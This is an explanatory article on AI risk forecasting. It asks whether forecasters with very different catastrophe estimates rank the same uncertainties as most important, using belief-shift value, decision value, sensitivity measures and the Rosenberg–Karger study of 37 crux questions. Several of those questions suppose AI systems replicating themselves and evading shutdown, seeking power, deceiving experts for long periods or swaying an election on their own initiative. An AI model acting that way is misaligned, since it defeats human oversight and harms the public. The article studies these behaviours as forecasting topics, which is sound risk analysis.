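# Do rival models of AI risk agree on which uncertainties matter most?

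## The question and the measures it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk model, in the broad sense, is any explicit account that yields a probability of an AI catastrophe or of a step towards one. It may be a computer simulation, a survey or one forecaster's chain of conditional probabilities. Their estimates differ enormously. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse, by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median of 20%. That is almost 170 times the 0.12% given by the sceptical group, who were mostly "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

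Two people that far apart will probably disagree on how much to spend against the danger, but they might still agree on what to investigate first. If both think it is most important to learn more about how difficult advanced AI is to control, a foundation or a ministry could fund that research without deciding whose estimate is right. No published study appears to have compared rankings of uncertainties across a full set of AI risk models. The evidence comes from separate cases, and their authors mean different things by an "important" uncertainty.

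### How far apart the estimates are

Several well-known researchers now put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around one in ten. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), whose title uses the common nickname for such estimates, reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists much higher estimates from Eliezer Yudkowsky, at over 95%, and Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.9%.

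Expert panels give lower estimates. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the two-group study, asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their median estimate for 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

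Estimates of AI risk differ partly because people answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a chance of human extinction. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", which some people could survive. Deadlines also vary, and many people give none.

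Differences in wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered one identically worded question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers were much closer together, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk suspects that the models largely repeat their training data, including published polls of experts. Agreement between forecasters' rankings of uncertainties calls for the same suspicion, because two forecasters who have read the same essays may list the same uncertainties in the same order without either having checked the list.

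People usually settle a forecasting dispute by choosing a precise event and a deadline, then waiting. Harford points out that this is not much use when the event is human extinction. This has led to interest in crux questions, which are about nearer events and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk.

### What there is to rank

Four large uncertainties recur in arguments about AI risk:

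- How hard alignment is: whether developers can make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them.
- When powerful AI arrives: the date by which AI outperforms people at nearly all economically useful mental work.
- How fast AI improves after that: whether the step from human level to far beyond it takes decades, years or months.
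- How society responds: whether governments, companies and the public notice the danger and act on it in time.

Rosenberg and colleagues found versions of most of these among the main sources of disagreement between their groups. Another was whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Someone who thinks it would can be pessimistic about alignment and still give a low probability of extinction.

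Nobody can directly observe how hard alignment is. A crux question replaces a large uncertainty like this with something observable, such as whether evaluators will find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Some published rankings order the large uncertainties, as inputs to a model, and others order crux questions. Comparing the two kinds of ranking requires judging which crux question belongs to which uncertainty, and people can dispute that judgement.

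### Belief-shift value

One way to rank questions is by how far their answers would move a person's probability. Belief-shift value is the average size of that movement, weighting each possible answer by how likely the person thinks it is. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this "value of information", but decision theorists use that name for a different measure, described below as decision value.

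Let U be the catastrophe and c the event that the crux question asks about. P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens. The formula is:

Belief-shift value = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Forecasters can score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The divergence D is how much a forecaster should expect that score to improve by using p instead of q, if p is the right probability.

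Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate rises to 28% if it does and falls to 15.7% if it does not. With base-10 logarithms, the divergence is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00266 for the fall. The belief-shift value is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045.

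On its own 0.0045 is hard to interpret, so the institute divides it by the largest value any question could have for Alice. That would be a question whose answer reveals the final outcome itself. Someone at 20% who learned for certain whether the catastrophe happens would gain, in expectation:

0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8) = 0.217

Alice's question therefore has 2.08% of the maximum value. This percentage is small, but it was similar to the typical value of the questions that the concerned group ranked highly.

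Percent of maximum matters a great deal when the people being compared have very different forecasts. For a forecaster at 0.12%, the maximum is only 0.0040. Even learning humanity's fate with certainty would produce a smaller raw belief shift for that person than Alice gets from one question about self-replication, so raw values would make almost any sceptic look impossible to inform.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they regard a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. The logarithm alone does not rank the moves that way, because the raw divergence for the second is nearly nine times that for the first. Dividing by each person's maximum reverses the order, giving about 4.9% for the first move and 0.8% for the second.

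Dividing by the maximum doesn't change a single person's ranking of the questions, because every value is divided by the same number. But members of a group have different maximums, so the question with the highest median raw value may not have the highest median percentage. A claim that two groups share a ranking should specify whether it is based on median raw values or median percentages.

All these numbers depend on conditional forecasts, which people find harder than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of estimating how much more or less likely a stock market crash would become if the Democrats won the next election. Only one election result will occur, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. Conditional forecasts are also ambiguous, because the condition can affect the risk or be evidence about it. Suppose the United States passes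 strict AI regulation by 2030. The rules might lower the risk, but their passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants took this kind of evidence into account. A question can therefore have a high belief-shift value because the event is a good warning sign, even if causing or preventing the event would not improve safety.

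A question can have a high value for two people even if its answer would not bring them closer to agreement. The institute uses a separate measure, the value of discrimination, for how much an answer is expected to narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. In its example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They would nearly agree once they saw whether the growth happened.

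### Decision value

A funder usually wants research to change what somebody does. Decision value is the expected gain from making a choice after learning an answer instead of before. It can be zero even when belief-shift value is large.

Take Alice's numbers from the self-replication question and suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. A government can buy a safeguard that removes a quarter of the risk, whatever the risk is. At a 20% risk, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by 5 units. At 28% the reduction is 7 units, and at 15.7% it is a little over 3.9.

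If the safeguard costs 3 units, the government should buy it now. Buying would be right after either answer, so waiting gains nothing and the decision value is zero. If the safeguard costs 4.5 units, the government should still buy it on present information, but if the self-replication never appeared, it would have paid 4.5 units to save about 3.9. Knowing the answer first avoids that loss of roughly 0.57 units, which has a 65% chance of occurring, so the decision value is about 0.37 units. Alice's beliefs move by the same amount in both cases, and only the price of the safeguard differs.

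Decision value thus needs more inputs than belief-shift value: a list of available actions, their costs, and some view of how bad the outcome would be. Two people who agree on every probability can still rank research differently because they have different options. Decision value is closer to what a funder cares about, but AI risk researchers will find it much harder to agree on its inputs.

### Output sensitivity and the form of the model

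Modellers more often use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each uncertain input. They can do this without considering anyone's beliefs or decisions.

In a toy model, the risk is the product of three probabilities. The chance that powerful AI arrives this century is between 0.8 and 1, the chance that it is misaligned is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the chance that society fails to contain it is between 0.3 and 0.5. With every input at its midpoint, the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 11%. If one input varies across its range while the others stay at their midpoints, the risk ranges from 9.6% to 12% for arrival, from 8.1% to 13.5% for failed containment, and from 3.6% to 18% for misalignment. Uncertainty about misalignment therefore matters most, followed by failed containment and then arrival. Fuller methods vary all the inputs at once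 to catch cases where two inputs matter mainly in combination.

The ranking depends heavily on the range given to each uncertain quantity. Arrival comes last in the toy model because the modeller was already fairly sure of it. A modeller who allowed anything from 0.1 to 1 would put it near the top. So two models with identical arithmetic can rank uncertainties differently because their modellers disagree about what is already known.

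Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the right value for an input, while structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps a model contains and how they combine. A rival modeller might reject the three steps and treat AI catastrophe as a constant hazard of 0.15% a year, which also comes to about 11% over 75 years. The two models give about the same total but share no inputs, so there is no ranking of inputs to compare. A sensitivity analysis within either model would not reveal the other.

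Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* about planners at a mainframe manufacturer. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Better data on demand would have refined their forecast but left the company just as exposed to a shift away from mainframes. Research on the most influential input in an AI risk model could go wrong in the same way if the model leaves out the step that matters.

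### Comparing two rankings

Once two people or models have ranked the same list, a rank correlation gives the similarity of the two orders as a number from −1, for exact reversal, to 1, for a perfect match. It takes no account of the sizes behind the ranks, which makes it suitable for people whose probabilities differ a hundredfold. The commonest version is Spearman's. For a list of n items without ties, take the difference d between the two ranks of each item, square the differences and add them up:

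Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here are three invented rankings of five uncertainties, where 1 means most important:

| Uncertainty | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Arrival of powerful AI | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed of later improvement | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Response of society | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Difficulty of killing everyone | 5 | 4 | 5 |

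Ben swaps Ana's bottom two items and Cleo swaps the top two. In each case the squared differences in rank add up to 2, so both have a correlation of 0.9 with Ana. With so few items, even 0.9 is modest evidence of agreement, because a random order has a one in 24 chance (5 of the 120 possible orders) of correlating at least that well with any given list.

For a funder who can pay for only one research programme, Ben's ranking is closer to Ana's than Cleo's is. Ana and Ben would both fund alignment, so their disagreement about fourth and fifth place would not affect the decision. Cleo would fund forecasting when powerful AI will arrive.

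Top-weighted measures account for this. One method replaces the ranks with Savage scores, named after the statistician I. Richard Savage, and computes an ordinary correlation between the scores. The score for rank i in a list of n is 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n. In a list of five, the top two items score 2.28 and 1.28, while the last two score 0.45 and 0.20, so swapping the top two lowers the correlation far more than swapping the last two. Ben's agreement with Ana becomes 0.98 and Cleo's drops to 0.63.

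The problem gets worse as lists grow, because agreement on a long tail of minor items raises Spearman's correlation. Suppose two funders rank the same 20 projects. One funder's first, second and third choices are the other's fourth, fifth and sixth, and vice versa, but they rank the rest identically. Spearman's correlation is 0.96, and the Savage version is 0.69. If each funder can afford only its top three projects, they will fund none in common.

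## When a ranking survives a large gap in probability

Two models can differ a hundredfold in their estimates of a risk and still rank the uncertainties in the same order. Whether they do depends on where the gap comes from and on what the ranking measures. The main example below uses invented models so that readers can check every step by hand.

### Why a common scale factor changes nothing

Suppose a model computes the risk R by multiplying a fixed number k by several independent uncertain factors:

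R = k × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and k contributes nothing because it is fixed:

Var(log R) = Var(log F₁) + Var(log F₂) + … + Var(log Fₙ)

A sceptic who divides k by 100 lowers log R by the same constant in every possible case. The variances on the right don't change, so each factor keeps its share of the total and the ranking stays the same.

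In the three-step toy model of arrival, misalignment and failed containment, suppose each input is equally likely to be at either end of its range. Misalignment, at 0.1 or 0.5, then accounts for 89% of the variance of the logarithm of the risk, failed containment for 9% and arrival for 2%. If a sceptic multiplies the model's risk estimates by 1/100, the average risk falls from about 11% to 0.11%, but these shares don't change.

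The ranking by ordinary variance of the risk also stays the same, because every factor's contribution becomes 10,000 times smaller. The ranking by belief-shift value is only approximately stable. If an answer multiplies a small risk r by some number m, and m averages 1, the belief-shift value is close to r times the average of m × log m. That average does not depend on r, so two people with low but very different estimates will rank the questions alike. The approximation gets worse at higher risks, and questions with similar values can change order.

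This assumes that the two people are equally unsure about each factor in proportional terms. A sceptic who puts misalignment between 0.001 and 0.005 meets that condition, because the top of the range is still five times the bottom. A more confident sceptic might put it between 0.002 and 0.003. The risk is again about 120 times lower than in the original model, but failed containment now ranks first, accounting for 55% of the variance, and misalignment drops to 35%.

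High and low estimates of a probability often differ in this way, because no probability can exceed 1. An estimate of 0.9 for the probability of misalignment can be too low by at most a ninth, while an estimate of 0.009 could be too low by a factor of a hundred, so someone with the lower estimate may have much more to learn about it.

### A reversal in decision value

Now take two models that do meet the condition. Model A puts the expected risk at 5% and model B at 0.5%, and they share two independent uncertain factors:

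- Factor X multiplies the risk by 0.5 or by 1.5, with equal chance.
- Factor Y multiplies the risk by 10.9 with a 1% chance, and otherwise by 0.9.

Both factors average 1 (for Y, 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1), so neither changes the expected risk until someone learns its value.

Y has the larger variance, at 0.99 (0.01 × 9.9² + 0.99 × 0.1²) against 0.25 (0.5²) for X. Y also has the larger belief-shift value in both models. With base-10 logarithms, it is 0.0043 against 0.0030 for X in model A, and 0.00037 against 0.00029 in model B. A funder using either measure would study Y first, whichever model was right.

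Suppose, though, that the funder is deciding whether to pay for a programme that would eliminate the risk, and considers the cost as bad as a 4% chance of the catastrophe. The programme is worth funding if the risk exceeds 4%, and the gain is the risk minus 4 percentage points.

Under model A, the funder should pay for the programme on present information, for an expected gain of 1 point.

- Learning X would show that the risk is 2.5% or 7.5%. At 7.5% the funder would still pay. At 2.5% the funder would cancel and avoid a net loss of 1.5 points. The decision value is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 points.
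- Learning Y would show that the risk is 54.5% or 4.5%. The funder would pay in either case, so the decision value is 0.

Under model B, the funder should not pay on present information.

- Learning X would show that the risk is 0.25% or 0.75%. Both are far below 4%, so the decision value is 0.
- Learning Y would show that the risk is 5.45% or 0.45%. At 5.45% the funder would pay and gain 1.45 points. The decision value is 0.01 × 1.45 = 0.0145 points.

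So the model A funder should investigate X and the model B funder should investigate Y. The models have the same structure and the same proportional uncertainties, and differ only in their distance from the threshold. A third model at 0.05%, a hundredth of model A's risk, gives no ranking. Even if both factors turned out as badly as possible, the risk would be 0.05% × 1.5 × 10.9, or about 0.8%, and the funder would still refuse.

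The reversal disappears if the price of the programme falls along with the risk. Under model B, a programme costing the equivalent of 0.4% is worth funding on present information, and X is again the only factor worth learning about. The ranking depends on the ratio of the risk to the threshold. A sceptic and a pessimist may therefore agree on what to investigate if each considers only programmes that look roughly worth their cost, although those programmes will differ.

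*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) splits the decision value of an input into the chance that learning it changes the choice and the average gain when it does. The chance and the average gain are 50% and 1.5 points for X in model A, and 1% and 1.45 points for Y in model B. Felli and Hazen applied the idea to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The original analysts had varied the inputs to see where the best treatment changed, and judged the choice sensitive to five of them. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, offered 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival, and perfect knowledge of any one of the five inputs was worth less than 1.2% of that. The most valuable single input, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five. Felli and Hazen had to choose the probability distributions themselves,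 based on ranges in the original paper, and assumed the inputs were independent.

Some analysts rank inputs only by how likely learning them is to change the decision. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that this ignores how much the change is worth. In a worked example from Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, an engineer must choose between three protection systems. Learning one parameter of the load has a 37% chance of changing the choice and is worth €336,000, while learning the strength of the cheapest system has a 36% chance and is worth €459,000.

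### Engineering models near and far from a threshold

Engineers face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to replace a structure that might fail. In the simplest version, replacement removes the danger and is worthwhile if the probability of failure exceeds the cost of replacement divided by the cost of failure. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) keeps the probability fixed and varies this threshold, which affects the ranking in the same way as changing the probability.

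One of their cases is the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, with a failure probability of about 3.7 in 10,000. A parameter of the sideways load on the foundation accounts for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of that probability. This parameter also ranks first by decision value when the threshold is 1 in 10,000, with 63% of the total across the four inputs compared, but it falls to third, with 28%, when the threshold is 1 in 1,000. The rate at which the soil gets stronger with depth accounts for less than 5% of the variance, yet its share of decision value rises from almost nothing at the lower threshold to 34% at the higher one. The estimates for the top three inputs varied by 16% to 26% between repeated runs, so their exact order at the higher threshold is uncertain, but this variation is much too small to explain the soil parameter's rise.

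The same paper also describes a class of models in which the ranking cannot reverse. In these models, failure occurs when a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs crosses a limit, and each input's decision value rises with its share of the sum's variance, whatever the threshold. Straub and colleagues tried two thresholds in an example with four inputs and a failure probability of 0.74%. The load ranked first and the same input ranked last at both, but the last input's share of the decision value fell from 10% at a threshold of 1 in 100 to 0.5% at 1 in 1,000. The threshold can therefore affect whether the lowest-ranked input is worth spending money on, even when the order stays the same.

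Factor Y breaks this rule because it is so lopsided, with a small chance of a very large increase. AI risk may well include factors like that. If a forecaster thinks AI will almost certainly remain manageable, but would think disaster very likely if one particular thing went wrong, their model contains a factor much more like Y than like a bell curve.

Sometimes no input is worth learning more about, even though some inputs strongly affect the result. The 2025 paper by Straub and colleagues compares three possible Swiss sites for a nuclear waste repository by the probability that erosion exposes the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock rises strongly affects that probability at each site. But one site, Nördlich Lägern, has the lowest probability at every plausible rate, so learning the rate would not change the choice. Neither would learning any other uncertain input.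 The comparison covers only erosion, one of 13 criteria in the real selection.

Their study of a flood basin on the Danube is the closest parallel to rescaling a risk. At a discount rate of 2%, the basin's expected benefits exceed its costs by €6.8 million. Uncertainty about indirect damage accounts for 34% of the variance in that figure, and resolving it would be worth €215,000. Lowering the discount rate to 1% gives all future flood damage more weight, much as a pessimist multiplies a whole risk model by a constant, and raises the expected net benefit to €27.7 million. The variance shares do not change, but the decision value of every input falls to practically zero because the basin is now worth building whatever the inputs turn out to be. Decision values peak at a discount rate of about 2.5%, where the basin just breaks even. Unlike X and Y, the inputs kept roughly the same relative importance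 throughout, so moving away from the break-even point can remove the value of research without reversing their ranking.

Safety analysts have a related problem when they rank the parts of a plant or spacecraft by importance. Borgonovo and Cillo point out in *Deciding with Thresholds* (2017) that the usual importance measures do not show whether an event could change a decision based on an acceptable level of risk. In *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* (2018), Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith looked for conditions under which the parts that matter most for safety also matter most for accepting or rejecting a design, and applied their results to a NASA safety model.

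### The decision behind each measure

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) introduced decision value, which he called information value, as a way to put a value on resolving uncertainty. Calculating it requires a list of options and payoffs, which forecasters often don't have. In *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (2018), Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues suggest treating the forecast itself as the decision and a scoring rule as the payoff. Many common sensitivity measures are then decision values for a particular kind of choice.

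Belief-shift value measures how much learning a factor helps a forecaster who reports a probability and receives a logarithmic score, while variance measures how much it helps someone who chooses a single number and loses the square of the error. A funder could be in the second position if its budget ought to match the risk and the harm from a mismatch grows with the square of the mismatch. The best budget then matches the expected risk, and the expected loss is the variance of the risk. Learning a factor lowers that loss by the variance the factor contributes.

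For this funder, Y beats X under both models, by 24.75 to 6.25 squared percentage points under model A and by 0.2475 to 0.0625 under model B. Ranking uncertainties by decision value therefore does not always make the models disagree. It did so for the programme because the programme was all or nothing. A funder who can adjust spending smoothly is more likely to agree with a rival about research, provided that overspending and underspending by the same amount are equally bad.

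The choice of scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking. In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues, the time until a critical event depends on two uncertain contributions to its rate. The second contribution is 19% more important than the first when measured by variance, but 11.5% less important when measured by a score that rewards an accurate forecast of the whole distribution. They argue that an analyst who reports a whole distribution should use the second ranking, because variance suits someone who reports only an average.

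Some sensitivity measures are designed to stay the same when the output is rescaled. *Invariant Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (Baucells and Borgonovo, 2013) measures how far learning an input's value is expected to shift the cumulative distribution of the output. One version uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the old curve and the new one. Any transformation that preserves the order of the outputs leaves this distance unchanged, whether a sceptic divides the pessimist's probability of catastrophe by 100 or divides the odds by 100. The comparison still assumes that the sceptic and the pessimist have the same inputs with the same distributions.

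This measure ranks X far above Y in both models. There is a 99% chance that learning Y would hardly move the curve, while learning X always moves it a long way. The variance of the logarithm also ranks X above Y in both models.

| Measure | X in model A | Y in model A | X in model B | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the risk (squared points) | 6.25 | 24.75 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |
| Belief-shift value (base-10 logarithms) | 0.0030 | 0.0043 | 0.00029 | 0.00037 |
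| Variance of the natural logarithm | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.495 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.020 |
| Decision value at a 4% threshold (points) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.0145 |

Each of the first four measures ranks X and Y the same way under models A and B, but two put Y first and two put X first. Agreement between rival models under one of these measures therefore depends on both their uncertainties and the measure, and it may not help a funder with a particular choice to make. Under model B, the measure that survives the most kinds of rescaling gives the top rank to the factor that is worth nothing at a 4% threshold. Borgonovo and colleagues also know of no scoring rule that always matches Kuiper's distance, a close relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and conjecture that there is none.

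Comparing decision values between funders also requires risk neutrality, which the calculations above assume by treating each percentage point of risk as equally valuable. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers two departments of one organisation that are equally risk-averse but face different gambles. For some levels of risk aversion, the first department's information gives the larger gain in expected utility, but the second department's is worth more money. The paper proves that these two rankings always agree across separate decisions only if the organisation is risk-neutral. If one foundation ranked research by expected utility and another by monetary value, they could therefore disagree even if they accepted the same AI risk model and had the same attitude to risk.

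### Structure, correlation and missing factors

Rival models rarely differ only by a constant. One may model catastrophe as a chain in which every step must go wrong, as Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument does, while another may list separate dangers, any one of which would be enough to cause it.

Suppose two independent failures are possible, the first with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If a catastrophe requires both, the risk is their product, or 1% at the midpoints. The first probability is the more important uncertainty, because varying it moves the risk between 0.5% and 1.5%, while varying the second moves it only between 0.8% and 1.2%.

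If either failure is enough, the risk is one minus the chance of avoiding both, or 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 51%. Varying the first probability now moves the risk between 50.5% and 51.5%, while varying the second moves it between 41.2% and 60.8%. The ranking has reversed, although the inputs and their ranges are the same. In a chain, proportional uncertainty matters, and the first probability is three times as high at the top of its range as at the bottom. With separate dangers, the uncertainty that matters is mostly in percentage points, which is small for a rare failure.

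Correlation between inputs undermines the derivation at the start, because the variance of a sum then includes covariances between pairs of factors. Suppose one factor for the difficulty of alignment and another for society's response each multiply the risk by 0.5 or 1.5. If they are independent, learning either one moves the estimated risk up or down by half. But society may respond strongly when alignment proves hard. If the two factors always offset each other, the risk is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 in every case, so learning how hard alignment is doesn't change the estimated risk, though it could still matter a lot for choosing safeguards.

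*A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke, 2013) gives a larger example, a model that adds up 21 inputs with equal variances, seven each with weights of −4, 2 and 1. If the inputs were independent, each one with weight 2 would explain 2.7% of the variance and each one with weight 1 would explain 0.7%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the figures are 6.4% and 9.2%, so the order of those two groups reverses. When any input is high, the inputs with weight −4 now tend to be high too, which pulls the total down, and an input with weight 2 offsets more of that pull than one with weight 1. Correlation does not always reorder the inputs. In the four-input example from the 2021 paper by Straub and colleagues, it separated two tied inputs but left the rest of the order unchanged.

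When independent factors multiply together, leaving one out of a model does not change how the others rank by variance of the logarithm. Two models could therefore agree perfectly on the factors they share while one omits the most useful question. Suppose model B's risk estimate is ten times lower than model A's because only model B includes the question of whether an AI could kill every living human. Model B gives this a 10% chance, and learning the answer would move its risk estimate to either 5% or zero. At 5% the funder would pay for the programme and gain 1 point, so the decision value is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points, almost seven times that of Y. This is the best single question to investigate under model B, but someone working only with model A would not think to ask it.

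## Concerned experts and sceptical forecasters on 37 questions

The study behind the medians of 20% and 0.12% comes closest to directly testing whether people with high and low estimates rank uncertainties alike. Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts from both groups on the same 37 crux questions, so readers can compare the groups' belief-shift values on each question. The top questions mostly differed between the groups. One question about dangerous AI capabilities mattered to both, though how much it mattered to the sceptics depends on the measure.

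### Recruitment and method

The study grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, in which specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some critics suspected that the superforecasters had spent too little time on the arguments for AI risk.

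For the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues chose fewer people and gave them more time. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the study can't show how common either view is.

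The participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise most of the other's case. But the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out at least the concerned group's first argument, that human survival also requires many things to go right. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

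The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the eight weeks, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for crux questions. Every two weeks the organisers turned roughly 11 of the most promising into precise questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They then spent about an hour on each of four further questions. Three of those four repeated a ten-minute question in nearly the same words, so the 37 questions cover 34 topics. The fourth was about explosive economic growth by 2070. All the other questions had deadlines around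 2030.

For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of an AI catastrophe if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for the probability of catastrophe if the event failed to happen. They worked it out from the other answers:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30%. Riley gave a 20% chance that several leading alignment researchers would become much less worried by 2030, and would lower the estimate to 15% if that happened. If it didn't happen, Riley's estimate under the formula would be (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.80, or about 34%.

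Some combinations of answers contradict each other. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot also say that an event has a 20% chance and would raise the risk to 1%, because the overall risk would then be at least 0.2% (20% of 1%). The organisers dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

### The questions at the top

The table lists the five questions with the highest median belief-shift value for each group. It leaves out the 2070 growth question, so the ranks cover the remaining 36.

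| Event by 2030 | Concerned rank | Sceptical rank | Concerned, % of maximum | Sceptical, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 1 | no value | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| War between major powers | 2 | 11 | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate and avoid shutdown (one-hour version) | 3 | 8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| The same finding (ten-minute version) | 4 | 16 | 1.74 | 0.05 |
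| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5 | 12 | 1.51 | 0.01 |
| Superforecasters' median risk estimate reaches 5% | 20 | 1 | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction | no value | 2 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 27 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 13 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
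| The US and China join an AI safety body | 19 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The two groups' top five questions do not overlap. The concerned group would learn most from news about alignment and from a war between major powers, while the sceptics would learn most from progress in lethal technology and from visible misbehaviour by AI. The sceptics' list fits their arguments during the project, when many of them stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone and doubted that AI systems would seek power by default.

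Each group's first choice was about whether people it trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that something important had happened by 2030, rather than as an opinion to copy. The superforecasters' opinions had some value for the concerned group, but the alignment researchers' opinions had none for the median sceptic. A funder can't do much with either question, because they would have to decide what might alarm superforecasters before commissioning research into it.

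The two groups agree more when the questions are ranked by percent of maximum. The concerned group's top five contains the same questions in a slightly different order. The sceptics' top five becomes the superforecasters' opinions, the one-hour replication question, lethal technology, AI that can deceive human experts over a long period, and the ten-minute replication question. Both replication questions are therefore in both groups' top fives. For either to resolve as yes, METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group must conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

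The sceptics' ranking changes this much because their initial estimates ranged from 3% down to 0.0000001%, so their maximums differed widely too. Medians can also obscure differences within such a varied group. The sceptics' median estimates were a 1% chance of the replication finding, an initial risk of 0.1%, and a risk of 1% if the finding occurred. One person holding all three views would have a belief-shift value of about 0.00006, roughly 80 times the sceptics' published median for the question.

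Six questions had no value for the median member of either group:

- whether US economic growth will average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI will write several published review articles and several top-ten phone apps
- whether the US government will require testing of AI systems before release
- whether Democrats and Republicans will differ sharply over the priority of AI
- whether researchers will publish four demonstrations of AI pursuing "convergent" subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any goal
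- whether experts in fields such as evolutionary biology and neuroscience will agree that most intelligent agents would pursue such subgoals

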